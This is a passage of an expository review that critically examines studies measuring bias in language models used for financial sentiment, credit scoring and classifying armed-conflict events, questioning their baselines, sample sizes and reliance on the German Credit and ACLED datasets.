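The distance is 0 when the probabilities do not change and 1 when they have nothing in common. Hadj Kacem and colleagues sorted the pairs from largest distance to smallest and gave them to FinMA in that order. The first 20% of pairs contained 73% of FinMA's flips, and the first 40% contained 90% of them. In random order, they would contain about 20% and 40%.

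The shortcut did not work for FinGPT: after 40% of the pairs had been tested, it had found about six percentage points fewer flips than random order. Even for FinMA, it is better for collecting examples of flips than for estimating how often they occur. An auditor who tested only the top 20% of pairs would report a flip rate more than 3.6 times FinMA's overall rate.

### What a changed label can mean

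If a model labels two texts differently, it has responded to some difference between them. This is evidence of social bias only if the group cue is the sole difference, and if changing that cue changes labels more often than an equally small edit unrelated to groups.

Many swaps in financial text fail the first condition. "Chinese exports fell" and "American exports fell" describe different events, with different consequences for a US company. Swapping "CEO" for "assistant" has the same problem. Changing "man" to "autistic man" adds information rather than swapping it, and FinMA and the classifiers had their highest flip rates in this category. Hadj Kacem and colleagues describe HInter as preserving meaning and grammar, but do not report having people check the pairs.

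The problem also arises outside finance. *BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025), a study of general sentiment models, discusses a sentence in CrowS-Pairs that attributes bad driving to a facial feature stereotypically associated with Asian people. Replacing "Asians" with "White people" makes the sentence nonsensical, so a model could rate the original as more likely without having learned the stereotype.

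Faulty pairs might also explain why DistilRoBERTa's scores located FinMA's flips so well. A swap that changes the financial meaning of a text should shift any competent model's probabilities. Both models' outputs would then change on the same pairs even if neither model was biased.

The second condition matters because some texts lie close to the boundary between two labels. Suppose a model rates a text as 49% likely to be neutral, 48% positive and 3% negative. Almost any edit could move two percentage points from neutral to positive and change the label. Kardkovács and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Seshadri and colleagues in which small edits to test sentences, meant to preserve their meaning, changed the measured bias considerably.

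A fair test would therefore include harmless rewordings of the same texts, such as "stated" for "said", and subtract their flip rate:

$$\text{excess flip rate} = \text{flip rate}_{\text{group swap}} - \text{flip rate}_{\text{harmless edit}}$$

If harmless edits flipped 3% of FinMA's labels, only about one percentage point of its 3.99% would be attributable to the group terms, whereas nearly all of it would be if they flipped 0.1%. The harmless edit should resemble the swap in size and position, so "tall man" would be a better comparison for "autistic man" than a changed verb. Audits that change the race of a mortgage applicant need the same control.

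Hadj Kacem and colleagues have no such baseline, only the random order used to judge the search method. They also do not report whether the changed labels tended to favour one group over another. Their results show that the five models are not perfectly stable, but not how much of the instability is due to social bias.

This also weakens their suggestion that firms could reduce bias by choosing small classifiers over large generative models. FinGPT's flip rate was about ten times FinBERT's, but FinGPT may be more sensitive to any change in wording. A model that labelled every text neutral would have a flip rate of zero but be useless, so flip rates need to be read alongside accuracy, which Hadj Kacem and colleagues do not report for these texts.

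Swap tests can miss bias as well as exaggerate it. Kardkovács and colleagues used language models to write and paraphrase their test sentences, and found that some paraphrases produced unequal labels when the original sentences had not.

### Forecast errors by the speaker's sex

Another approach compares a model's errors on real events, which requires no artificial pairs. Sawhney, Aggarwal and Shah (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Bias in the Multimodal Analysis*, did this with earnings calls, in which executives discuss quarterly results with analysts and investors by phone. They used 559 calls from 2017 by 277 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Women made up 11.8% of the speakers.

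The task was to forecast how much a company's share price would fluctuate after the call. For daily returns $r_1, \dots, r_n$ with average $\bar{r}$, the quantity to predict is the logarithm of their standard deviation:

$$v = \ln \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - \bar{r})^2}$$

Araci's FinBERT converted the transcript into embeddings, and another program extracted 26 measurements of the speaker's voice, such as pitch and intensity. A separate neural network turned these inputs into a forecast. Sawhney and colleagues compared the network's mean squared error, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, for calls by men and calls by women.

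| Input | Men, 3 days | Women, 3 days | Men, 30 days | Women, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.615 | 0.943 | 0.202 | 0.362 |
| Voice only | 0.684 | 1.059 | 0.182 | 0.362 |
| Text and voice | 0.603 | 0.898 | 0.165 | 0.308 |

The errors were larger for women with every input and over every period tested, including 7 and 15 days. Sawhney and colleagues attribute this gap to the small number of women in the training data and to differences between male and female voices. Thirteen of the 26 voice measurements differed significantly between the sexes. When they retrained the network on different proportions of men and women, the gap was much smaller when the numbers were equal.

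They also conclude that adding speech makes the bias worse, but their results only partly support this. The gap was largest when the network used voice alone. However, adding voice to text narrowed the gap over 3, 7 and 30 days, and widened it only over 15 days. The text-only version, which relied on FinBERT, also had a clear gap.

The main weakness is the small sample, since only 16 of the 112 calls in the test set (14.3%) were by women. The 3-day gap for text was 0.33. A single forecast that missed by 2 would add $2^2/16 = 0.25$ to the women's average squared error, so one or two unusual companies could account for most of the gap. Sawhney and colleagues trained the network five times, which shows how much the results vary with the randomness of training, but they tested it on the same 16 calls by women each time. If those companies happened to have less predictable share prices, any model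 would have made larger errors on them. Squared errors also have no direction, so the results do not show whether the network overestimated or underestimated the risk of companies with female speakers.

### Preferences for companies and sectors

Models can also favour some companies over others. Chuang and Yang (2022), in *Buy Tesla, Sell Ford*, tested BERT and the 2020 FinBERT by asking them to fill the gap in "We should ___ the [company] stock". They did this for 2,653 companies in the Russell 3000, an index of the largest US-listed companies, and compared the probabilities of two words:

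$$P_{\text{buy}} = \frac{P(\text{"buy"})}{P(\text{"buy"}) + P(\text{"sell"})}$$

Chuang and Yang take 0.5 as the ideal score. FinBERT's average was above 0.9, and BERT's was lower but also significantly different from 0.5. Chuang and Yang suggest that human language tends to be positive, and that the analyst reports and earnings calls in FinBERT's training text were even more so. A high average may therefore reflect how often each word appears in financial text more than any preference for the companies.

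Differences between sectors are more informative, but they were small. Compared with companies in other sectors, financial companies had a "buy" probability 0.88 percentage points lower in BERT and 0.83 points lower in FinBERT. For materials companies, it was 2.22 points higher in BERT and 1.09 points higher in FinBERT. Eight of the eleven sectors differed significantly from the rest in BERT, against five in FinBERT, two of them only at the lenient 10% level. This FinBERT has its own vocabulary, so it is the version trained from scratch. Training on financial text therefore gave it a much stronger overall tendency towards "buy" without making the sector differences more widespread. The significance levels need some caution, because Chuang and Yang's table marks BERT's effect for health care as highly significant although its size is 0.00.

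In *FinTrust*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked eleven newer models nearly the same question. Three of the models were trained for finance. They summarised the differences between sectors with Cohen's $d$, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The table gives the average size of $d$ across sectors.

| Model | Type | Average Cohen's $d$ |
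|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | general-purpose | 0.17 |
| DianJin-R1 | financial | 0.22 |
| Fin-R1 | financial | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 | general-purpose | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | general-purpose | 0.28 |
| Llama 4 | general-purpose | 0.35 |
| XuanYuan-FinX1 | financial | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 | general-purpose | 1.10 |
| o4-mini | general-purpose | 1.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | general-purpose | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | general-purpose | 1.18 |

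Financial training does not explain the pattern, since two of the financial models are near the top of the table and the third is in the lower half. Part of the jump from 0.35 to 0.94 may come from the measurement method. Hu and colleagues used the probabilities of "buy" and "sell" where these were available, and otherwise counted how often the model answered "buy". They cite reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, as an example of models that needed the second method. Four of the five highest-scoring models are reasoning models. A standardised gap can also look large when the underlying difference is small, if companies within each sector get very similar scores.

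Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024), in *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, studied a task closer to practice than filling in "buy" or "sell". They asked seven general-purpose models to rate passages from Japanese earnings reports, published between 2019 and 2023, on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (good). Each model rated each passage twice, once with the company's name in the instruction and once without it. The difference between the two scores is their measure of company-specific bias. The percentages below come from their counts of valid answers.

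| Model | Name raised the score | Name lowered the score | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 4.8% | 17.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.7% | 16.9% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 8.8% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.3% | 4.2% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 4.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.0% | 16.2% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.1% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

Nakagawa and colleagues say the models changed their scores in about 10–20% of cases, which is true of five of the seven. GPT-3.5 changed its score in almost a third of cases. Qwen2-7B rarely did, but it gave valid answers to both questions for only 1,876 passages, compared with about 10,000 for each of the others. Nearly all the changes were by a single point. The models are now old, and the better ones of their time tended to change their scores less often.

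Including the company's name mostly raised GPT-4o's scores and mostly lowered Claude 3 Haiku's. Nakagawa and colleagues write that GPT-3.5 was biased against small companies, but in their own figures the companies it favoured were smaller. Companies whose scores rose averaged −2.02 on their measure of company size, and those whose scores fell averaged −1.80.

This test also lacks a baseline. Adding a name lengthens the instruction, and some scores might have changed just as much with an invented company. A real name can provide relevant information. For GPT-3.5, shares in companies whose scores rose went on to outperform, by 1.4 percentage points over 60 trading days, shares in those whose scores fell, after adjustment for general market movements. The difference was not significant for most of the other models. The models were released in 2023 and 2024, and their training data may have included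 the companies' later results, so the name could have led GPT-3.5 to use information about what happened next.

A preference for materials companies over banks is not demographic bias, because companies and sectors are not social groups and investors have legitimate reasons to prefer some to others. The preference becomes a problem when it persists regardless of the evidence. Chuang and Yang compare the result to allocative harm, arguing that favoured companies could attract more capital while others struggle to raise money, and that prices could become more volatile. These effects would eventually harm people, such as employees of a company that cannot finance its growth or savers whose pension fund overpays for a popular stock. If the companies a model disfavours were more often run by women or located in poorer regions, its preferences could also affect social groups unequally, but none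 of these three studies tested for that.

Nakagawa and colleagues use an economic model to show how such a preference could affect prices. A fraction $\mu$ of investors follow biased language models and misjudge the next price of a share by $b_t$, which varies around a long-run average of $\bar{b}$. With an interest rate of $r$, the price today is

$$p_t = 1 + \frac{\mu (b_t - \bar{b})}{1+r} + \frac{\mu \bar{b}}{r} - \text{discount for risk}$$

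The third term shows how a small but lasting bias builds up. If a fifth of investors expect a price that is always 0.01 too high and the interest rate is 5%, the term equals $0.2 \times 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.04$, or 4% of the share's fundamental value of 1. The last term lowers the price, because unpredictable bias makes the share riskier to hold. The formula shows what could happen if many investors relied on models with the same bias, but it does not measure any effect on actual markets. The disagreement between models in the table above suggests that some of their biases would cancel out.

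### Models that assess borrowers

Credit tests come closer to allocative harm, since the model's answer could decide who gets a loan. In *Empowering Many, Biasing a Few*, Feng, Dai and colleagues (2023) built a domain-specific model called CALM by fine-tuning the chat version of Llama 2 on about 45,000 examples from six datasets covering credit scoring, fraud, company bankruptcy and insurance claims. One of these, the public German Credit dataset, describes 1,000 borrowers by 20 attributes, including age, sex and whether they are foreign workers, and records each one as a good or bad credit risk.

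Feng and colleagues used two measures of bias. The equal opportunity difference is the true positive rate for the group they regard as disadvantaged minus the rate for the other group. The average odds difference is the mean of that difference and the same difference in false positive rates. Negative values mean the model is less favourable to women, people over 45 or foreign workers. Feng and colleagues treat values below -0.1 or above 0.1 as a warning sign. The table shows their results for German Credit.

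| | Women | Over 45 | Foreign workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Equal opportunity difference* | | | |
| ChatGPT | 0.101 | 0.137 | −0.023 |
| GPT-4 | 0.010 | −0.104 | 0.289 |
| CALM | −0.121 | −0.075 | −0.250 |
| *Average odds difference* | | | |
| ChatGPT | 0.005 | 0.108 | 0.093 |
| GPT-4 | −0.156 | −0.092 | 0.040 |
| CALM | −0.116 | −0.103 | −0.207 |

The two measures can differ widely. By the first, a true positive gap of 0.010, GPT-4 treated men and women almost identically. But the average of the true positive and false positive gaps was −0.156, which implies a false positive gap of $2 \times (-0.156) - 0.010 = -0.322$. Among people who were bad risks, GPT-4 therefore rated women as good risks 32 percentage points less often than men.

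CALM's largest gap was against foreign workers. Feng and colleagues trace it to the training data, in which foreign workers had a good rating only 0.75 times as often as others. Models are generally expected to reproduce patterns in their labels, but Feng and colleagues did not run the same bias test on Llama 2 before fine-tuning, so the gap could also have come from the base model. CALM's gaps by sex on a fraud dataset and by age on a travel insurance dataset were all below 0.07.

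CALM was also not accurate enough for a lender to rely on. It classified 56.5% of the German borrowers correctly, while Llama 2, which gave nearly every borrower the same answer, scored 66%. The best conventional system that Feng and colleagues cite reached 80%.

Hu and colleagues used German Credit differently in *FinTrust*. They described each borrower in words and asked each model whether the person was likely to default. Then they changed the borrower's age, sex or race and checked whether the answer changed, as in the flip tests on news sentiment. Adding up their categories gives the following results for eight of the eleven models.

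| Model | Type | Correct | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1 | financial | 68.7% | 9.0% |
| DianJin-R1 | financial | 69.8% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | general-purpose | 49.9% | 20.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | general-purpose | 48.5% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | general-purpose | 49.0% | 30.4% |
| o4-mini | general-purpose | 49.0% | 56.7% |
| XuanYuan-FinX1 | financial | 55.7% | 69.2% |
| Llama 4 | general-purpose | 52.9% | 95.3% |

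Hu and colleagues conclude that models fine-tuned for finance are typically fairer. The results for Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1 seem to support this, but those for XuanYuan-FinX1 do not. Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1 may also look fair only because they predict repayment for nearly every borrower. In German Credit, 700 of the 1,000 borrowers are good risks, so a model that always predicted repayment would be right 70% of the time and would never change its answer. Both models score close to 70%. Hu and colleagues do not report how often each model predicted default, which would test this explanation.

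The high rates of change are equally hard to interpret. Where a model allowed it, Hu and colleagues set the temperature to 0.8, so the model drew its answers partly at random. Suppose a model answers "yes" 20% of the time for a given borrower, whatever the person's age, sex or race. Two independent answers will differ with probability $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$, and five answers will fail to agree with probability 0.67. The benchmark would count this as instability towards personal characteristics. Llama 4's 95% rate is weak evidence of discrimination because the identical question was not repeated to measure how much of the change was random.

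### When the format of the application matters

Lenders usually store loan applications as rows in a table, but a language model reads text. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) tested whether the way these rows are converted to text affects the model's accuracy and fairness. The same applicant might appear as "{age: 32, sex: female, loan duration: 48 months}", as "age is 32, sex is female, loan duration is 48 months" or as "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan for 48 months". They also tested plain lists and the formatting codes used for web pages and scientific papers.

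They tested ten models on German Credit and on loan data from Ghana and the United States. Two were versions of FinMA, and the other eight were general-purpose Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. Their summary table gives 614 applicants for Ghana and 1,451 for the United States, but it seems to swap the two datasets, because the 13 features it lists for Ghana match the US dataset in their appendix.

In the first format, no language model was as accurate as logistic regression, a standard statistical method that Azime and colleagues trained on the same data. In other formats, a few results were slightly better than logistic regression's, such as FinMA's with lists on the German data. Showing the models up to eight solved examples, balanced by sex, generally made them more accurate but not reliably fairer. With eight examples, some formats produced gaps of more than 0.10 in the Ghanaian data. More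 natural sentences did not consistently help either.

The next table gives the gap in true positive rates between men and women for the first format, without solved examples. A positive figure means that creditworthy women were less likely than creditworthy men to get a loan.

| | Germany | Ghana | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinMA-7B-full | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| FinMA-7B-NLP | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
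| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 27B, instruction-tuned | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | −0.08 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Random guessing | 0.38 | −0.03 | 0.35 |

Azime and colleagues take FinMA's 0.16 as a sign that models trained for finance may amplify historical gender bias. But random guessing, which cannot discriminate, produced a gap more than twice as large. The German test set has about 200 people. Suppose 140 of them are creditworthy and 45 of those are women. For a lender that approves half of each group at random, the standard error of the gap is

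$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{45} + \frac{0.25}{95}} \approx 0.09$$

FinMA's gap is less than two standard errors from zero, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap for random guessing is more than four standard errors from zero, which is too large to be chance under these assumptions, so either the groups were smaller than assumed or the calculation contains an error. Either way, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of financial training, because none of the eight general-purpose models is the one FinMA was built from.

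The zero gaps do not prove fairness either, because a model that approves everyone, or no one, has no gap between groups. Azime and colleagues found that the models often gave all applicants the same answer. Their more useful finding is that the format alone can change the measured gap, so a lender that tests one format and deploys another does not know the gap in the system it uses.

### The limits of German Credit

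All three credit studies use German Credit, as do studies of whether debiasing works, so its flaws affect much of what researchers know about language models and lending. The dataset covers only 1,000 borrowers, and just 37 of them belong to the smaller of the two groups defined by foreign-worker status. Feng and colleagues list 300 borrowers in their test set, but the accuracies they report are possible only with a different number, such as 200. A random sample of 200 to 300 would contain about 7 to 11 people from the smaller group, so changing the decision about one person could shift that group's approval rate by ten percentage points or more. CALM's gap of 0.25 could depend on the decisions about two or three people.

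The data are also much older than the models. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping traced them to loans made in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. One of Hu and colleagues' prompts describes a bank balance in Deutsche Marks, which Germany replaced with the euro in 2002. Lending practices, jobs and women's financial independence have changed greatly since the 1970s, so a model's treatment of these borrowers may not predict how it would treat today's applicants. The dataset has been public since 1994, so a language model's pre-training data may include the borrowers and their outcomes.

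Grömping also found mistakes in the published explanation of the codes. The code labelled female in the standard version of the dataset covers single men as well as women who are or have been married, so researchers who use it to compare men with women are comparing men with a mixed group. This affects the sex gaps that Feng and colleagues and Azime and colleagues report for Germany. It matters less for Hu and colleagues' flip test, which changes the sex stated in the description and does not depend on the borrower's real sex.

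Like any record of repayment, the dataset leaves out people the bank refused, so it cannot show whether a model would correct or repeat unfair refusals.

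## State and non-state actors in models that classify armed conflict

Models that turn news reports into conflict data can also treat armies, police forces, rebels and militias unequally. Belonging to the state's forces is not a protected attribute like sex or race, but the unequal treatment can still harm civilians. If a model records soldiers' attacks on villagers as fighting between armed groups, aid agencies that rely on the data may overlook the villagers.

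*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, by Hoffmann Muki and Olukunle Owolabi, compares four general-purpose models with two domain-specific ones on events in Nigeria and Cameroon. One of the domain-specific models was built from one of the general-purpose models, which allows a before-and-after comparison of a kind that is rare in finance. Muki and Owolabi conclude that domain training makes models more accurate and balances their errors, but leaves them biased in favour of state forces. Their figures support the claims about accuracy and balanced errors better than the claim about remaining bias.

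### What the event labels mean

The data come from Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), a project whose researchers code reports of political violence and protest from around the world. ACLED assigns each event one of six types.

| Type | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Battles | Armed clashes between two organised armed groups |
| Violence against civilians | Attacks on unarmed people by an organised armed group, including abductions |
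| Explosions and remote violence | One-sided use of bombs, shells, drones and similar weapons |
| Protests | Peaceful demonstrations, including those that others attack |
| Riots | Violence or destruction by demonstrators or mobs |
| Strategic developments | Other important events, such as arrests, looting and peace talks |

Battles and violence against civilians can be hard to distinguish. ACLED recorded the killing of two separatists by security forces in Kumbo, Cameroon, as violence against civilians, but the killing of two kidnappers by a Nigerian task force as a battle. The full descriptions may explain the difference, which depends on whether the people killed could fight back.

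International humanitarian law permits attacks on combatants and prohibits targeting civilians, so Muki and Owolabi treat the choice between these two labels as a judgement of legitimacy. False legitimation occurs when a model labels violence against civilians as a battle, and false illegitimation when it labels a battle as violence against civilians. The two rates are

$$\varepsilon_{FL} = \frac{\text{attacks on civilians labelled as battles}}{\text{all attacks on civilians}}, \qquad \varepsilon_{FI} = \frac{\text{battles labelled as attacks on civilians}}{\text{all battles}}$$

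The measure of bias is the difference $\Delta_{LB} = \varepsilon_{FI} - \varepsilon_{FL}$. A positive value means that the model mislabels battles as attacks on civilians more often than the reverse.

ACLED itself does not describe battles as lawful. For example, it counts civilian deaths in crossfire as part of the battle. The formulas also leave out who was fighting. A battle mislabelled as an attack on civilians could make either the soldiers or the rebels look like criminals, so $\Delta_{LB}$ cannot show which side a model favours.

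### Two models trained on African events

Muki and Owolabi made AfroConfliBERT by fine-tuning ConfliBERT, the model pre-trained on conflict text, on 81,104 ACLED events from Africa. They made AfroConfliLLAMA by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same events with low-rank adaptation. The four general-purpose models they tested were Llama 3.2 3B itself, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B.

The researchers chose small models because they are quick and cheap to run, and the results may not apply to much larger commercial models. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) tested commercial models from four companies on 90 simulated conversations about conflicts, but that is a different task from classifying events.

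Each model classified 1,000 events per country from 2020 to 2024, half involving state actors and half non-state actors. In the table, false illegitimation is given as a percentage of battles, and false legitimation as a percentage of attacks on civilians.

| Model | Accuracy, Cameroon | Accuracy, Nigeria | False illegitimation, Cameroon | False illegitimation, Nigeria | False legitimation, Cameroon | False legitimation, Nigeria |
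|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfroConfliBERT | 94.3% | 97.2% | 0.59% | 0.98% | 0.28% | 0.00% |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 96.4% | 97.0% | 0.29% | 0.24% | 0.83% | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.8% | 78.5% | 10.32% | 6.11% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.8% | 65.4% | 18.29% | 11.25% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.9% | 79.3% | 4.72% | 0.73% | 1.66% | 1.10% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 66.2% | 76.0% | 4.13% | 1.22% | 1.66% | 0.73% |

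Gemma labelled 62 of the 339 Cameroonian battles as violence against civilians, an error called false illegitimation, and never labelled violence against civilians as a battle. Llama showed the same pattern to a lesser degree, and fine-tuning reduced its false illegitimation rate in Cameroon from 10.32% to 0.29%. Mistral and OLMo made the two errors about equally often in Nigeria, so the general-purpose models do not all share Gemma's tendency.

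The adapted models are balanced largely because they are accurate. AfroConfliBERT confused battles with attacks on civilians only three times in Cameroon and four times in Nigeria. All four Nigerian mistakes were false illegitimation, but four errors among 409 battles produce a difference of only one percentage point.

The general-purpose models also had a harder task, because their prompt named the six types without defining them. For example, ACLED classifies looting as a strategic development. When militants looted two houses in Waza, Cameroon, all four general-purpose models classified this as violence against civilians, a reasonable answer without the definitions. Both adapted models, which had been trained on thousands of ACLED's classifications, gave the expected answer. The comparison therefore does not show whether the adapted models were less biased or had just learned the coding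 rules better. A fairer test would give the general-purpose models the definitions.

AfroConfliLLAMA did about as well as AfroConfliBERT, even though it lacked ConfliBERT's extensive pre-training on conflict text. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the labelled events.

### Why state forces receive fewer violence labels

Muki and Owolabi tested whether the models favoured one side by comparing how often they applied the label "violence against civilians" to state and non-state actors. The table gives the rate for state actors minus the rate for non-state actors, in percentage points. The parity difference covers all events. The true positive gap covers events that ACLED labelled as violence against civilians, and the false positive gap covers all others. An asterisk marks an error-rate gap that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

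| Model | Parity difference, Cameroon | True positive gap, Cameroon | False positive gap, Cameroon | Parity difference, Nigeria | True positive gap, Nigeria | False positive gap, Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfroConfliBERT | −5.8 | −1.0 | +8.4* | −30.7 | −4.0 | −0.6 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | −11.6 | −3.8 | +1.3 | −31.7 | −6.6* | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −11.2 | −3.3* | −4.8 | −36.4 | 0.0 | −17.7* |
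| Gemma 3 4B | −4.0 | −0.7 | +2.9 | −18.2 | −1.2 | +2.6 |
| Mistral 7B | −16.4 | +2.9 | −14.5* | −32.3 | −22.5* | −5.3* |
| OLMo 2 7B | −10.2 | +8.9* | −8.3* | −32.7 | −12.5* | −7.3* |

The study's abstract reports that in Nigeria the models "legitimized" state actors 36.5% more often "in identical tactical contexts". This figure directly follows a sentence about the adapted models, but their differences are 30.7 and 31.7 points. The closest figure in the table is Llama's 36.4. A missing violence label is also not the same as legitimation, since the model may have labelled the event a protest or an arrest instead of a battle.

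The contexts also differed, because the parity difference compares all state events with all non-state events without matching them by what happened. As with repayment in the loan example, even an accurate model would show a gap if state forces attacked civilians in a smaller share of the sampled events than non-state actors did.

The published figures show how much of the gap this explains. Let $v_S$ and $v_N$ be the shares of state and non-state events that ACLED labelled as violence against civilians. Let $t_N$ and $f_N$ be the model's true and false positive rates for non-state actors, and $\Delta t$ and $\Delta f$ the gaps in the table. Then

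$$\text{parity difference} = (v_S - v_N)(t_N - f_N) + v_S\,\Delta t + (1 - v_S)\,\Delta f$$

The first term reflects differences in ACLED's labels, and the other two reflect the model's unequal errors. For AfroConfliBERT in Nigeria, the last two terms are a weighted average of −4.0 and −0.6 points, so unequal errors account for at most 4 of the 30.7 points and ACLED's labels account for the rest. With 273 attacks on civilians in the Nigerian sample, these figures imply that ACLED gave that label to roughly 12% of state events and 43% of non-state events. A model that copied ACLED's labels perfectly would have a parity difference of about −31 points.

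In Cameroon, the same calculation gives roughly 30% for state events and 42% for non-state events, so a perfect copy would have a difference of about −12 points. AfroConfliBERT's −5.8 looks fairer only because its false positive rate was higher for state events. The gap of 8.4 points amounts to about 29 extra state events wrongly flagged. Since the model mislabelled only two battles as violence against civilians, nearly all of these must belong to the other four types, such as looting by soldiers. $\Delta_{LB}$ misses them because it covers only battles and attacks on civilians. The false positive gap is the clearest sign of actor bias in AfroConfliBERT, and it runs against state forces.

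Comparing Llama with AfroConfliLLAMA shows why error rates matter more than parity here. In Nigeria, fine-tuning reduced the false positive gap from 17.7 points to 0.8, so the model largely stopped producing more false positives for non-state groups than for state forces. The parity difference fell by less than 5 points. AfroConfliLLAMA missed a larger share of attacks by state forces than by others, but the gap of 6.6 points represents about four events, because the Nigerian sample contains only about 60 attacks by state forces. The table also contains 24 tests of error-rate gaps, of which about one would be significant by chance.

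### Rules that depend on the actor

ACLED's labels depend partly on who acts, so a difference in labels does not necessarily reflect an equal difference in behaviour. An arrest by police within the normal judicial process can be a strategic development, while an arrest by a rebel group usually counts as an abduction and therefore as violence against civilians. If police shoot peaceful demonstrators, ACLED records a protest with excessive force. State forces can therefore harm many civilians without receiving many labels of violence against civilians. ACLED's *Conflict categories* (2025) adds groupings that depend on the actor by design, with "repression" covering only state forces and "terrorist activity" excluding them.

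Battles cause a further problem because they have two sides, and Muki and Owolabi list one main actor per event without explaining how they chose it. ACLED lists the two sides in no meaningful order. If the main actor was the one listed first, and the army usually came first, the state group would contain more battles, and so a smaller share of attacks on civilians, only because of the listing order.

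A better test of favouritism would change only the actor in a description. Muki and Owolabi describe replacing "Police" with "Unidentified Armed Group", but the actor substitutions in their detailed results only swap terms for state forces, such as "military" and "security forces". A test that swaps state and non-state actors should avoid descriptions of arrests, because ACLED's rules can require a different label for an arrest when the actor changes.

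### ACLED as the standard of truth

ACLED supplied the labels used to train and test the models. The researchers who code events for ACLED also wrote the short event descriptions. A model can learn which phrases they tend to use for battles and which for attacks on civilians. An accuracy of 97% therefore measures how well a model predicts ACLED's labels from ACLED's own descriptions, and accuracy on ordinary news articles could be lower.

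The training and test events may also overlap. All the test events and all 81,104 training events come from Africa, and Muki and Owolabi do not say that they kept the two sets apart. If a test event was also in the training data, AfroConfliBERT's answer could reflect memorisation. Removing exact duplicates would not fully solve this, because ACLED records each day of a continuing clash as a separate event, often with similar details. Training on earlier years and testing on later ones, or testing on countries absent from the training data, would be safer.

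Muki and Owolabi estimated which part of each of 20 event descriptions most influenced AfroConfliBERT. It was a verb such as "killed" in 12 descriptions and a punctuation mark in the other 8. They suggest that the model may partly rely on memorised patterns in the text.

ACLED limits some errors by having a regional manager and then a global team review each researcher's coding for consistency (ACLED, 2023). But consistent coding cannot correct a false report. According to ACLED's *Sourcing* (2023), the project sometimes uses reports from defence ministries and armed groups, although it knows they have reasons to exaggerate their successes. It checks large or unusual claims against other sources and, when accounts conflict, prefers local media, human rights organisations and the United Nations.

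If an army reports killing ten fighters in a remote village, but the dead were unarmed farmers and no one else reports the event, ACLED could record a battle. A model that had learned to repeat such errors would pass the test, as with the biased loan decisions, while a model that classified the event as an attack on civilians would receive a false illegitimation error. Some of Gemma's 62 errors could be of this kind, but the number can't be determined from the data.

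Muki and Owolabi call ACLED a gold standard. Öberg (2025), in *Measurement Sophistry*, disputes the evaluation they cite, noting that ACLED's researchers had no independent record of events and used their own data as the baseline for comparing four datasets. Öberg directs a competing dataset, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, but the objection also applies to testing models against ACLED. Agreement with ACLED is good evidence that a model has learned ACLED's system but weaker evidence that it describes the conflict accurately.

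### Loaded wording

Muki and Owolabi also added or replaced words in event descriptions and counted how often the labels changed. They included harmless edits, such as changing the day of the week, as a baseline. The financial sentiment study by Hadj Kacem and colleagues has no such baseline.

Adding "violating human rights" to descriptions of events in Cameroon produced the highest flip rate, 66.7%, or four changed labels out of six. The count pools the answers of all six models, so the result seems to come from a single event. Its 95% confidence interval is 22% to 96%.

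The results are stronger for Nigeria than for Cameroon. Across the six models, "unprovoked" changed 21.1% of 114 labels in Nigeria and "using excessive force" changed 19.3%, compared with 4.4% for harmless edits. Neither phrase had a significant effect in Cameroon, where harmless edits changed 12.2% of labels. In Nigeria, condemning phrases changed 34.2% of OLMo's labels and 26.3% of Mistral's, compared with 7.9% for AfroConfliBERT and 10.5% for AfroConfliLLAMA. In Cameroon, condemning phrases changed 17.5% of Llama's labels but harmless edits changed 26.7%, so the effect of condemning phrases needs to be judged against that baseline.

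Muki and Owolabi argue that such phrases leave the facts unchanged and that a model should ignore them. This isn't always true under ACLED's rules, which classify severe overreach by law enforcement as an attack on civilians. "Using excessive force" could therefore be a good reason to change the label. But when asked to explain their labels, the general-purpose models cited the added or altered wording in only 8% to 18% of the cases where the label had changed.

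### Examples in the prompt

Fine-tuning requires thousands of labelled events, so Muki and Owolabi tried putting a few solved examples in the prompt instead. The table shows the number of errors on events in Cameroon with no examples, three per category and five per category. The first number in each cell is battles labelled as violence against civilians, and the second is violence against civilians labelled as battles.

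| Model | No examples | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62 / 0 | 22 / 9 | 34 / 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35 / 0 | 19 / 15 | 12 / 13 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 / 6 | 32 / 1 | 36 / 1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 14 / 6 | 11 / 6 | 38 / 3 |
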